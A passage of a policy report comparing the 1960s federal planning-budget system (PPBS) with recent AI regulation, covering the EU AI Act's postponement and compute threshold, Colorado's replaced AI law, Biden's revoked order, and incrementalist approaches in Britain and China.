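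This is close to what Schultze and Rowen had wanted all along, and Harlow agreed that the productive parts could survive without the framework. People still disagree about whether the government had to impose the framework to get them. Havens thought reformers always have to oversell an idea to get it accepted, which then leads to disappointment. If so, the failure was an unavoidable part of winning acceptance. But nobody tried the cheaper alternative of hiring a few hundred analysts and letting each department use them as it liked.

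### Why the Pentagon kept it

The Defense Department had a long head start. In the late 1940s, according to the comptroller of the time, it took "269 pots of money" to run one military hospital. A 1949 law gave the Pentagon a comptroller, and by May 1950, according to Wilson, he had drafted a budget with a handful of broad categories, such as personnel and procurement. RAND's economists spent the 1950s studying the costs of weapons and how to choose between them. McNamara could hire people who had worked on these problems for years and shared a vocabulary. He also understood their studies and used them, one of the things Marvin and Rouse found missing in most other agencies.

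Defence work suited long plans. In the 1950s an average major weapon took close to ten years to develop, so the costs that a five-year plan was supposed to reveal were large and reasonably predictable. The benefits were harder to measure. Staats classed missiles with flood defences and civil defence as programs whose benefit is a kind of insurance, and nobody had any experience of fighting a nuclear war. Defence analysts got round this by agreeing on intermediate measures, such as how many missiles would survive an attack. Health analysts similarly agreed to count deaths, but Head Start's evaluators could not agree on what to count.

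Hitch also avoided a fight that the civilian agencies later lost. His staff grouped the department's work into nine major programs, with nearly a thousand program elements below them. But the budget that went to Congress kept its old categories for each service. "We decided to leave the budget structure undisturbed," he said. Translating between the two versions every year took a lot of work, but the Pentagon had the staff to do it.

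McNamara's department also expected less from PPBS than Johnson did. Johnson had hoped it would identify the nation's goals, but Alain Enthoven, who ran the department's systems analysis office, insisted that PPBS "does not make the strategy". People had to choose the strategy, and could then use the system to work out what forces the strategy required and what those forces would cost.

Enthoven's remark was partly defensive, since his office's calculations did influence how many missiles the country bought and therefore what it could threaten to do. But it fits the Vietnam War. Enthoven and his colleague Wayne Smith wrote in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that PPBS had played no part in the war's crucial decisions. Critics sometimes blame McNamara's numbers for the war, and he did rely on misleading ones, such as counts of enemy dead. But those came from military reports, not the budget system.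 If Enthoven and Smith were right, the government's best-equipped planning system had almost no part in the department's most important work.

The version that survived in Defense was somewhat different from McNamara's. Under McNamara, civilian analysts in his office wrote the main planning papers, and the Army, Navy and Air Force commented on them. By the mid-1960s the services had hired their own analysts to argue back. In 1969 and 1970 Melvin Laird, the new Secretary of Defense, and his deputy, David Packard, reversed the roles. They told each service in advance how much money it could expect and let it propose how to divide the money. Wilson finds that today's procedure looks very similar to the one Laird and Packard left in 1970, so making the system less centralized may have saved it.

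Program budgeting lasted in Defense, but critics said it worked poorly. In the 1960s, two to nearly three years could pass between the start of planning and the first spending. In 1980 Franklin Spinney, a Pentagon analyst who wanted reform, complained that the system was "infected by bureaucratic gaming" and that staff worked to meet its deadlines instead of adjusting to events. In recent years about 25,000 people have worked on the department's budgets. When American strategy turned to competition with China, critics compared the process to Soviet central planning, and Congress used its defence law for fiscal year 2022 to set up a commission to reform it.

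The commission's final report, in March 2024, recommended replacing the system with a new one that would connect budgets more closely to strategy and let officials move money more easily during the year. In January 2025 the department published a plan to carry out the recommendations. That summer, American Affairs still described McNamara's system, with modifications, as the department's budgeting procedure.

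Wilson had predicted in 2023 that minor changes were the most likely outcome. He suggested that the old system had been good enough, partly because the United States outspent every rival, and thought that past reformers had often exaggerated its faults. He may be right on both points. A department with that much money can keep using a slow procedure, but most civilian agencies in 1971 lacked the money to do so.

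### Two similar failures

The same ideas spread outside the federal budget, where the Bureau's timetable was not a factor. In the 1960s planners built large computer models to forecast where the people of a whole city would live, work and travel, often decades ahead. Douglass Lee, an American planner, reviewed them in "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" (*Journal of the American Institute of Planners*, 1973) and found them close to useless for making policy. They were meant to represent everything at once and to serve too many purposes. They needed enormous amounts of data but gave results too coarse for decisions about a particular neighbourhood. They were also so complicated that when a forecast looked wrong, nobody could easily find out why. Lee advised planners to start from a specific policy problem and build the simplest model that would help with it.

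The modellers had computers, money and several years, so their failure supports Wildavsky's explanation more than the one about haste. But Lee dismissed the models too early. In a 1994 survey, Michael Wegener found about a dozen working models that planners had applied to real cities, mostly to study land use and transport. By then data and computers had improved, and the modellers knew better which questions to leave out.

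Ida Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley, studied what happened when aerospace engineers applied systems analysis to social policy. In the mid-1960s California paid four aerospace companies about $100,000 each to study crime, waste, transport and the state's handling of information. The companies had plenty of skilled analysts, which the civilian agencies lacked under PPBS, but Hoos argued in *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972) that their skill did not carry over. A missile engineer works for a customer who has stated the objective and controls all the parts, whereas nobody controls all the parts of a crime problem and people disagree about the objective. In her view the engineers knew little about the subjects they were studying and tended to define each problem by the data they could get.

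Staats had also warned Congress that measures may "simply be creatures of what data is available". California's experiment was small, and a few months is very little time to understand crime, so haste could explain part of the result. But the experiment does show that hiring good analysts who knew nothing about schools or hospitals would not have been enough for the civilian agencies.

### What carries over to laws on AI companies

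An AI regulator can have much stronger powers than the Bureau had, because an AI law governs private companies instead of the government's own spending. If a department sent in a worthless memorandum, the Bureau could complain or recommend a smaller budget, and Congress might restore the money. A regulator that can block a release or impose a fine does not have to rely on goodwill. But a department had little to gain from hiding the facts about a bus program, while a company may have billions of dollars depending on a test result. The armed services also took about five years to hire analysts who could argue with McNamara's, whereas AI companies already employ people who know more about their models than any official does.

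The problem that carries over most directly to AI governance is analysis done apart from the real decision, though it affects some duties more than others. If a law requires a company to publish a risk assessment for every new model, the company can set the release date first and have a separate team write the assessment by then, just as a department could finish its memorandum after settling its budget. An approval step, such as the one in the MONITOR Act, is harder to bypass because the company cannot release the model without it. But the company may still leave approval to its lawyers while the engineers build whatever they would have built anyway. Outsiders could check for this by asking how often an assessment delayed or changed a model.

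Measurement will be harder in some areas than in others, as it was for GAO. Evaluators can count the software flaws a model finds, or compare how well beginners carry out a laboratory procedure with and without its help. These cases resemble Upward Bound, which had good records and accepted units. Measuring whether people are gradually losing control over AI systems is more like the Head Start evaluation, which could measure some things but not what mattered most. The power to halt a dangerous model is like Staats's missiles and flood defences. In a good year nobody uses it, so the regulator will find it hard to show that it was worth the money.

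When PPBS failed, the government still had a budget because the old procedure had kept running alongside it. An AI approval system has no such fallback. If it works badly, it may hold up harmless models for months or let through a dangerous one, with only the courts and general consumer law to deal with the damage. Parallel running, which did so much harm to PPBS, could therefore be useful here. A regulator could test models and write mock decisions for a year before any became binding, then compare the decisions with what happened after release. The 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act would leave time for that if the government hired the evaluators early enough. Hashim and colleagues were right that the delay is dangerous if frontier models improve as fast as they expect, but the civilian agencies' four months are a warning against cutting it very short.

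The bills in Congress are narrow enough to avoid much of Wildavsky's objection, since a regulator of about five similar companies would not have to compare health with schools. It would still have to compare a risk of disaster with the benefits of a useful product, and there is no agreed unit for that. The EU's AI Act is much broader and closer to what Johnson attempted.

Limited authority may be a bigger obstacle for an AI plan than scale. McNamara could use a program budget because the services answered to him. A regulator in the Commerce Department could block a model, but it could not order the armed forces to stop using one, and it would have no say over developers in China. An AI plan that depends on several governments or on agencies with equal standing looks less like the Defense budget than like the foreign affairs budget that Senator Jackson doubted anyone could run.

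An AI law would probably not end as quietly as PPBS did in 1971, when few people outside the government noticed because they didn't rely on the system. Consumer groups, insurers and the families of people harmed by AI would notice if a safety regulator stopped work, and under a statute some of them might be able to sue, as the American Lung Association did over air pollution. If the law required outside audits, the firms that earned their income from them would also defend them, whether or not the audits caught anything, much as a budget staff of 25,000 helps to keep the Pentagon's procedure in place. To guard against keeping ineffective audits, Congress could make the regulator publish each year the number of audits that had led a company to change or delay a model. Carlson's figures for 1969 were a rough attempt at the same thing, and the agencies' critics and defenders have both relied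 on them ever since.

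## What happened to detailed AI rules written in advance

The Bureau of the Budget had to narrow PPBS within three years, and the European Union has had to rewrite part of its AI Act sooner than that. An amendment postponing many of the Act's duties came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties were due to apply. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before the original took effect. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months.

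These three cases are not necessarily failures of planning, since a law can fail for several reasons. The drafters may have misjudged the technology, or officials may have lacked the staff and tools to carry the law out. Either problem would be strong evidence against detailed rules written in advance. Companies may have lobbied against the law, which would count slightly against such rules because a broad law gives more industries a reason to fight it. A new government may have wanted something else, but that would be weak evidence either way, since a change of government can end a small, sensible policy as easily as a grand one.

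### Sorting AI by its use

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few "unacceptable" uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their general behaviour, and allowed high-risk uses if the supplier met a list of requirements. Suppliers of chatbots and other limited-risk systems mainly had to make clear that people were dealing with a machine. The draft left almost everything else alone.

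The EU's AI Act treats a program that sorts job applications as high-risk, because a bad one can deprive people of their living. The supplier has to assess the risks, check the training data for bias, keep records, make sure a person can oversee the program, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. A program that recommends songs might use the same mathematics, but its supplier has none of these duties.

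The 2021 draft of the AI Act classified systems by use, which works only if somebody can name the use. A large language model can write a poem, sort job applications and find flaws in software, and the draft had no chapter for such models. The Parliament and the Council (which represents the member states' governments) added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a research briefing updated in October 2026. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission published its draft. Negotiators settled the chapter in December 2023, after France, Germany and Italy had tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct.

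The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act missed the most important development in the field, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Lawmakers could repair the omission because the EU legislates slowly and the Act was still a draft when ChatGPT appeared. If they had passed the 2021 text within a year, the law would have had no rules for these models.

### The standards that came late

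The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. It requires "appropriate" accuracy, for example, but an engineer cannot tell from that word whether a hiring program passes if it wrongly rejects 3% of good applicants. Harmonised standards, which are technical documents from European standards bodies, are supposed to supply the missing detail. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

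In May 2023, the Commission asked two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and then a new one the Commission set for August 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, they published one standard in October 2026, on AI suppliers' quality management, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It pointed companies to a code of practice instead, although following the code does not bring the same presumption.

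The one finished standard covers how a company organises its work, a subject on which standards bodies have decades of experience. Standards for accuracy and bias are harder to write because people disagree about what to measure. For example, when male and female applicants differ as groups, a hiring program usually cannot both reject them at equal rates and be equally accurate for each. This may explain some of the delay, though standards on easier subjects are often late too.

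### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments under which the high-risk rules would start only after it had confirmed that the standards and guidance were ready, or on a final date if they never were. This was a kind of if-then commitment, triggered by officials' readiness. The Parliament preferred fixed dates so that companies could plan, and adopted that position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reported.

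Talks between the institutions then stalled. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* traced the breakdown to a dispute over machinery and medical devices. The centre-right in Parliament, with German backing, wanted these products to follow their own safety laws instead of the AI Act, while the centre-left and several governments objected. The compromise exempted machinery from the Act's direct requirements. Medical devices remained covered, but the Commission was told to identify, by August 2027, duties that duplicate other product laws. Parliament voted on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU, and the two institutions signed the final text on 8 July.

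That text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), produced the following position for December 2026.

| Duty under the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Eight original bans, including social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | New, in force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 |
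| Marking AI-generated images, sound and text | In force since August 2026 for new systems and since 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, exams and credit | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| Training staff to understand AI | In force, but weaker: companies must support staff's learning without guaranteeing a level |

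Each month of the postponement also adds systems that the high-risk rules may never cover. If a company starts selling a hiring program in November 2027, the rules that take effect the next month will not apply to it unless the company significantly changes the design. If the program is meant for public authorities, however, the company must comply by August 2030.

Fixed dates also bring back the problem that caused the delay. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or lawmakers will have to pass another postponement. The Commission's version would have allowed for a few more months' delay without a new law, but the Commission's own slowness could then have delayed companies' obligations to protect people.

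Other amendments tightened the Act. The European Union gave the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office oversees a chatbot inside Google Search, while a national authority oversees a hospital's triage software. The AI Office can fine companies and add daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily turnover. Lawmakers also called on the Commission to give the office enough permanent expert staff, without saying how many.

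### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The lawmakers gave two reasons in the preamble: standards were late, and national governments had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. Politicians who give way to pressure have a motive to blame administrative delays, but the missed deadlines are on record and began before the Omnibus. With no standards, and in some countries no authority to answer questions, a start in August 2026 would have gone badly whatever the lobbyists wanted.

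Poor foresight about the technology explains little of the delay. The Commission did not foresee general-purpose models, yet the chapter on them, added late, took effect on time. The postponed rules were the ones it had designed most carefully, for uses such as hiring and credit that people already understood in 2021.

The Act's older high-risk rules were harder to administer than its general-purpose chapter, even though their subject was easier to foresee. A handful of large companies and one regulator could start on the general-purpose chapter with a code of practice. The high-risk rules needed authorities in 27 countries, standards for many industries, and thousands of companies to know which category they were in.

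Lobbying explains some of the content. Delayed standards justify a later date for every product, but they do not explain why machinery was removed from the Act's direct requirements while medical devices were not. German political backing is a better explanation. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich noted in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that commentators also saw pressure from the Trump administration, which wanted looser rules for large American companies. European Digital Rights and other campaign groups feared losing protections they had worked for years to win. The final law only partly supports these concerns, since it kept the duties on the big American labs' models.

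Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act and when it proposed the Omnibus, but opinion among governments had shifted in between. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) compared American, European and Chinese policy documents from 2020 to early 2025 and found that all three had moved towards softer rules and more concern for innovation. The documents were chosen for their prominence, so the study is better evidence of a change in official language than of its causes. Still, if even China moved the same way, flaws in the design of the AI Act cannot fully explain the change in Europe.

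Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complained from the other side that the Omnibus was "more cosmetic than real." Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and sets too many requirements for high-risk systems, and that the EU has only delayed the problem. Raposo is right about most of the postponed duties. A hiring company that could not afford them in 2026 will probably find them almost as expensive in December 2027, though it should have standards to follow by then.

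Meanwhile the Commission has begun to use its powers over model developers. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in late November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, whether these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. In a letter Uuk summarised, campaigners and researchers urged the Commission to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

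### A threshold of 10^25 operations

The chapter on general-purpose models contains the Act's most precise technical rule, a compute threshold. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 (ten million billion billion) operations to train it. Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

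The European Commission says it wanted to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones, and that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros. Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4 is about twice the threshold, so lawmakers in 2023 were setting it just below the best model then on sale. Computation is also more practical than tests of ability because a developer can calculate it before training starts. The Commission can still put a model below the threshold in the same category if its impact is equivalent, but someone has to notice the model first.

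The 10^25 threshold has become outdated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) found that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 operations by April 2025, and two had passed 10^26. It forecast that between 103 and 306 would pass 10^25 by the end of 2028. Most of those will be well behind the frontier, but the regulator will still be reading their safety reports.

The threshold can also miss powerful models. In pre-training, the long first stage, a model learns from huge amounts of text. Developers then improve it with further training, which also counts towards the threshold. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, includes fine-tuning (additional training on selected examples) and the making of artificial training data. A developer that uses 8 × 10^24 operations on pre-training and 3 × 10^24 on fine-tuning reaches a total of 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.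 But a modest amount of well-chosen further training can make a model much more capable, so two models with the same total may differ widely in what they can do.

Computation that a model uses while answering does not count toward the EU's threshold. Modern models can work on a hard problem for minutes or hours, trying several approaches, and they usually do better the longer they run. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. If it uses 10,000 times as much computation on each answer, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27, a hundred times the threshold.

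The cost limits this problem but doesn't remove it, because the dangerous uses are the most likely to justify the price. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the stretched version costs $100. Few people would pay that for help with an essay, but a criminal gang attacking a bank would, and so would an AI company using the model for its own research.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined how developers could exploit gaps in such rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques they identified for reaching frontier capabilities while staying under a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more computation to generate answers. Regulators would have trouble catching even crude evasion because no government has an independent technical way to check the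 training compute a company reports (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

Raising the threshold to 10^26, a proposal described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, would deal with the first problem but worsen the second. In April 2025 it would have cut the list from about 30 models to two, and it would have given a developer ten times as much room to build a smaller model and run it for longer. As a possible fix, Ord suggested a rule covering every model above 10^26, plus those above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, that were trained to benefit from long answers. That would fit the technology better, but officials would have to decide which training counts.

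Another option is a moving threshold, such as one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that this rule would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but a dangerous model could drop off the list because a rival had built a larger one, even though its own capabilities had not changed.

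### An easy amendment that nobody made

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must adjust the thresholds "when necessary" to keep up with technical progress, and it can do so without new legislation. This power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it.

By July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks, also favoured a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, expected the Commission to brief governments in September. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had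 still not committed and that tens more models were about to cross the threshold. In September 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

The Omnibus changed dozens of articles and went from proposal to law in eight months. Changing one threshold required an easier procedure but made no visible progress in fourteen months. This is most likely because the high-risk rules would have put companies in trouble on a set date, whereas an outdated threshold inconveniences a few developers and never causes a crisis. The Commission also had a fair reason to hesitate, since no single number is right. Lawmakers who want a threshold kept up to date should probably set a deadline for reviewing it, as Congress did for American air pollution standards.

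### Colorado's law that never began

In May 2024, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the first American law to put broad duties on the makers and users of high-risk AI. It covered systems used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and required companies to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact, and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

The law was to apply from February 2026. Legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) described as a lighter regime. The replacement drops the duty of care, the risk programs and the impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, and give them more information if the decision goes against them. The new law is due to apply from January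 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quoted Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, who called the first "pretty aggressive" and said he was "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time. State Senate President James Coleman gave an example of what the new law is for. He once applied for a job under the name Rashad and heard nothing, then applied as James two weeks later and got the job.

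His example better supports the old law. A notice would have told him that a program had read his application, but rejected applicants can seldom apply again under another name. Someone has to compare many applicants, and the impact assessments that legislators have now dropped were the most likely place for that to happen.

Lobbying was the main cause. *Colorado Act Legislation*, from Taft, another law firm, describes several years of negotiation between consumer groups and an industry that warned companies might stop doing business in the state. Rodriguez's comments also suggest some misjudgement of how much the state could ask for, which was more a political error than a technical one. Nobody can say whether Colorado had the capacity to administer the law, because no official ever had to enforce it. The state kept the same governor and the same sponsor throughout, but the government in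 Washington changed, and Holland & Knight (2026) lists federal opposition and the lawsuit as background to the law's replacement. Colorado's experience is evidence that a single state has trouble holding out against both the industry and the federal government, but it can't show whether impact assessments work.

### Biden's order and its deadlines

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was closer in form to PPBS than the AI Act is, because it mostly instructed the government's own departments. Researchers at Stanford University counted 150 requirements in it. Most had deadlines, typically 90, 180, 270 or 365 days after Biden signed. Departments had to write guidance, hire specialists, name a chief AI officer and report on risks in their fields.

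The departments largely did what they were told. In October 2024 the White House reported that they had completed on time all of the more than 100 actions due in the first year. The White House was assessing its own work, as Carlson had done at the Bureau of the Budget in 1969. But GAO checked 13 requirements on management and staffing that year and found that the agencies it examined had met them all.

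Completing a task often meant publishing a document, however, and it is harder to know what changed as a result. The order's main requirement for companies was to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department collected some information under emergency industrial powers, and in September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule for regular reports, which it had not finished when Biden left office. Pistillo and Villalobos noted that the order also left unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards the total. In April 2025, researchers could identify only two publicly available models above the threshold, so it had hardly begun to matter.

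President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as the Republican platform had promised the previous summer. Some technology companies and investors had attacked the order as a burden on innovation, but the election decided the matter. Foresight and capacity had little to do with it. The lesson for lawmakers is about legal form, since a new president would have needed Congress to repeal the same duties in a statute.

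Parts of the order survived its revocation. Trump's budget office issued its own instructions on government AI in April 2025, and they kept the chief AI officers, each agency's list of the AI systems it uses, and extra checks for high-impact systems. Havens saw much the same thing happen with program budgeting. Budget staff kept using its methods after the government abandoned the framework.

### The same causes in 1971

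The table compares the AI cases with PPBS.

| Cause | EU AI Act | Colorado | Biden's order | PPBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor foresight | Real for general-purpose models and the threshold, small for the delay | Mostly political | Small | Large: nobody knew how to compare unlike programs |
| Missing capacity | Main cause of the delay | Untested | Small for documents, larger for the reporting rule | Large: too few analysts and too little time |
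| Lobbying | Shaped the details, including machinery | Main cause | Some | Small from companies, larger from budget staff and Congress |
| Change of government | None, though opinion shifted | Federal only | Main cause | Small: Nixon kept the system for over two years |

The AI Act has most in common with PPBS. In both, central officials ordered everyone to start on a schedule that depended on tools nobody had yet built. Critics of PPBS blamed its failure on its hurried start. But the EU standards bodies had nearly two years before their first deadline and still missed it, so more time might not have saved PPBS. The EU's experience better fits the view that some of the work was inherently hard, at least when attempted for the whole economy at once.

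PPBS had few outside opponents because it imposed nothing on companies. AI laws do, so lobbying was a much larger cause of what happened in Colorado than any account of PPBS's end in 1971 would suggest. Narrowing a law to a few frontier developers reduces the administrative work but does not remove this opposition, since those developers are among the richest companies in the world.

### Whether amendment means the law is working

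Defenders of the AI Act, however, argue that a legislature is doing its job when it changes a timetable it finds unworkable. They say the Act's drafters expected such changes, because they included regular reviews and powers to update the technical parts. The Omnibus kept the Act's structure and added a ban on "nudification" apps, which had spread since 2024, without waiting for a separate law on the subject.

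Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue more generally that governments don't have to choose between acting now on bad information and waiting until it is too late, because they get more than one attempt. In their view, changing AI rules after learning more is "not an embarrassing bug but a crucial feature". They recall that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers. They want regulators to collect evidence throughout a law's life, and to improve how they learn as well as what they know. They do not claim that the Omnibus meets this standard, and they are uneasy about how sure both sides of the dispute were that they were right.

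The defenders are right about the nudification ban. People saw a new harm, and lawmakers banned it in terms narrow enough to leave medical uses alone. Officials learned less from the postponement. They made the useful discovery that they were not ready, but they learned nothing about whether the high-risk rules protect job applicants, because those rules had never applied to anyone. Colorado's legislators knew even less about the effects of the law they replaced. Legislators who change a rule before it starts are responding to forecasts of its costs, and those forecasts usually come from the companies that would bear the costs.

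Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser also say little about who would gather the evidence or pay for it. They warn that governments prefer stability, so rules tend to stay in place when the facts change. The compute threshold supports their warning. Colorado's law and Biden's order, however, disappeared quickly, perhaps because few people had yet organised their work around them. By 2028 European companies will have paid for audits and hired compliance staff, and the high-risk rules may then be much harder to change, even if there is good evidence for changing them.

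## Whether small steps in AI policy add up in time

The EU, Colorado and the Biden administration all lost work because they wrote detailed AI rules early, and an incrementalist would have started with less. But small steps can also fail if they come late or conflict with each other. Britain, China, California and the Trump administration have all regulated AI piece by piece.

### Dror's conditions

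In "Muddling Through—'Science' or Inertia?" (*Public Administration Review*, 1964), Yehezkel Dror sets three conditions for small steps. The present policy must be tolerable, and both the problem and the means of dealing with it must be stable. A small improvement to a bad policy usually leaves it bad, and an army's expertise in cavalry is little help in choosing tanks. *Assessing incrementalism*, a later review of the debate, places Dror with Etzioni among the early critics who feared that Lindblom was endorsing a conservative, piecemeal way of making policy.

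AI problems differ in how well they meet these conditions. Discrimination in hiring is an old harm that laws have addressed for decades, so an official who adds a rule about software can judge it partly by the effects of earlier rules. AI that automates AI research fails all three conditions. Governments have no earlier policy to adjust, so the first small step is a weak policy.

Dror did not specify how much stability is enough, and his objection also counts against planners, because if the past is a poor guide to a small change, it is a worse guide to a large one.

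### Bendor's model

By the 1990s the argument over muddling through had gone on unresolved for thirty years. Bendor (1995), in *A Model of Muddling Through*, tried to restart it by putting Lindblom's claims into mathematical form and checking which followed. He examined three claims: that it helps to attack the same problem repeatedly, that it helps to have several decision makers working on it, and that officials should look for new options close to the present policy.

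In the process behind these claims, an official repeatedly finds an alternative to the current policy, compares the two with limited ability to judge, and keeps the one that looks better. The search is "local" when the alternatives resemble the current policy.

A simplified example shows how far such a loop can get. Suppose that 30% of the alternatives reaching a regulator would improve on her present policy, and that she judges each one correctly 80% of the time. In any round she has a 24% chance of adopting an improvement (0.3 × 0.8) and a 14% chance of adopting something worse (0.7 × 0.2), so her policy tends to get better. As it does, fewer alternatives would improve on it. Once only 20% would, both chances are 16%. If gains and losses are about the same size, the policy then stops improving on average, at a level that is decent but some way short of the best.

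Decisions are more accurate when several regulators make them together. If three regulators each judge correctly 80% of the time and decide by majority, they are right about 90% of the time, and the policy keeps improving until only about 10% of the alternatives would beat it. This works only if they make their mistakes independently. Three regulators who all rely on the same company's figures will probably make the same mistake.

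Bendor found that Lindblom's claims about repeated attempts and several decision makers hold as long as policies in different areas do not conflict, or conflict only in certain ways. Even these claims fail with other realistic kinds of conflict. For example, a data protection regulator might restrict the use of records on applicants' ethnicity, while an equality regulator needs the same records to test hiring software for bias. Each could improve its own policy every year while undoing the other's work.

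Bendor concluded that the claim for local search, which means making small changes to existing policy, is invalid in many plausible settings. For example, local search can fail when two changes are useful only together, such as inspectors and the power to halt a model. But this result doesn't establish whether local search would fail for AI policy.

Bendor returned to Lindblom twenty years later and found, according to Stanford GSB's *Jonathan Bendor*, that incrementalism as a whole theory was a "spent intellectual force" but that its parts were flourishing. He noted that they were doing so especially in computer science and operations research, often combined with a step that picks the best option found. This is probably because a computer program can try millions of small changes and get a score for each almost at once, while a government gets a few tries in a decade and people argue about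 how well each one worked.

### Britain's existing regulators

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection. Each was to apply five principles in its own field: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. The white paper created no new legal duties.

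Gikay (2024), in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism*, gave the fullest academic defence of the UK's incremental approach. He mainly criticised the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which he called "compartmentalised". He argued that the EU chose this list largely to match its existing product safety laws, and that the Act regulates some harmless systems too heavily while missing some dangerous ones. He also argued that regulators should consider how often a feared harm actually happens, since technical or organisational safeguards may prevent it. He wanted Britain to adopt one general principle for judging risk in context and let each regulator apply it.

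Part of this argument looks stronger now than it did in 2024, since the dispute that stalled the EU's amendments was about how the AI Act fitted with product laws for machinery and medical devices. But Gikay was comparing an adopted law with a plan, and had no results from Britain. Regulators also need staff who understand the context in which they are judging risk. Hiring software falls between the data protection and equality regulators, and no existing regulator was responsible for general-purpose models.

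The next steps came slowly. In February 2024 the government asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April, thirteen months after the white paper. In July 2024 a new Labour government promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not published a bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had introduced a private member's bill in November 2023 to create a central AI authority. It lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election, and he introduced it again in March 2025.

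In June 2025 Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which loosened the restrictions on fully automated decisions about people, provided that they can ask for a human review. This may have been good policy, but it meant that one of Britain's few legal steps on AI reduced a protection and did not move towards the law that ministers had promised.

Britain's most useful small step may have been the AI Safety Institute, which it set up in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Before deciding what the law should be, ministers hired technical staff to test models. But the institute has no legal power to demand access to models, so it can test only what companies agree to share.

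### China's separate rules

China wrote a new rule for each kind of system as it appeared. The Cyberspace Administration, which polices the internet, led all of them.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose which videos people see, took effect on 1 March 2022. Companies had to let users switch off personal recommendations, and services able to influence public opinion had to register their algorithms with the government. China's rules on synthetic media, such as faked video, took effect on 10 January 2023. They required labels on content that could mislead people, and consent from anyone whose face or voice a company's tool would alter.

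China issued its synthetic media rule on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It published a draft rule for generative AI in April 2023, and the final rule took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. The EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect two years later.

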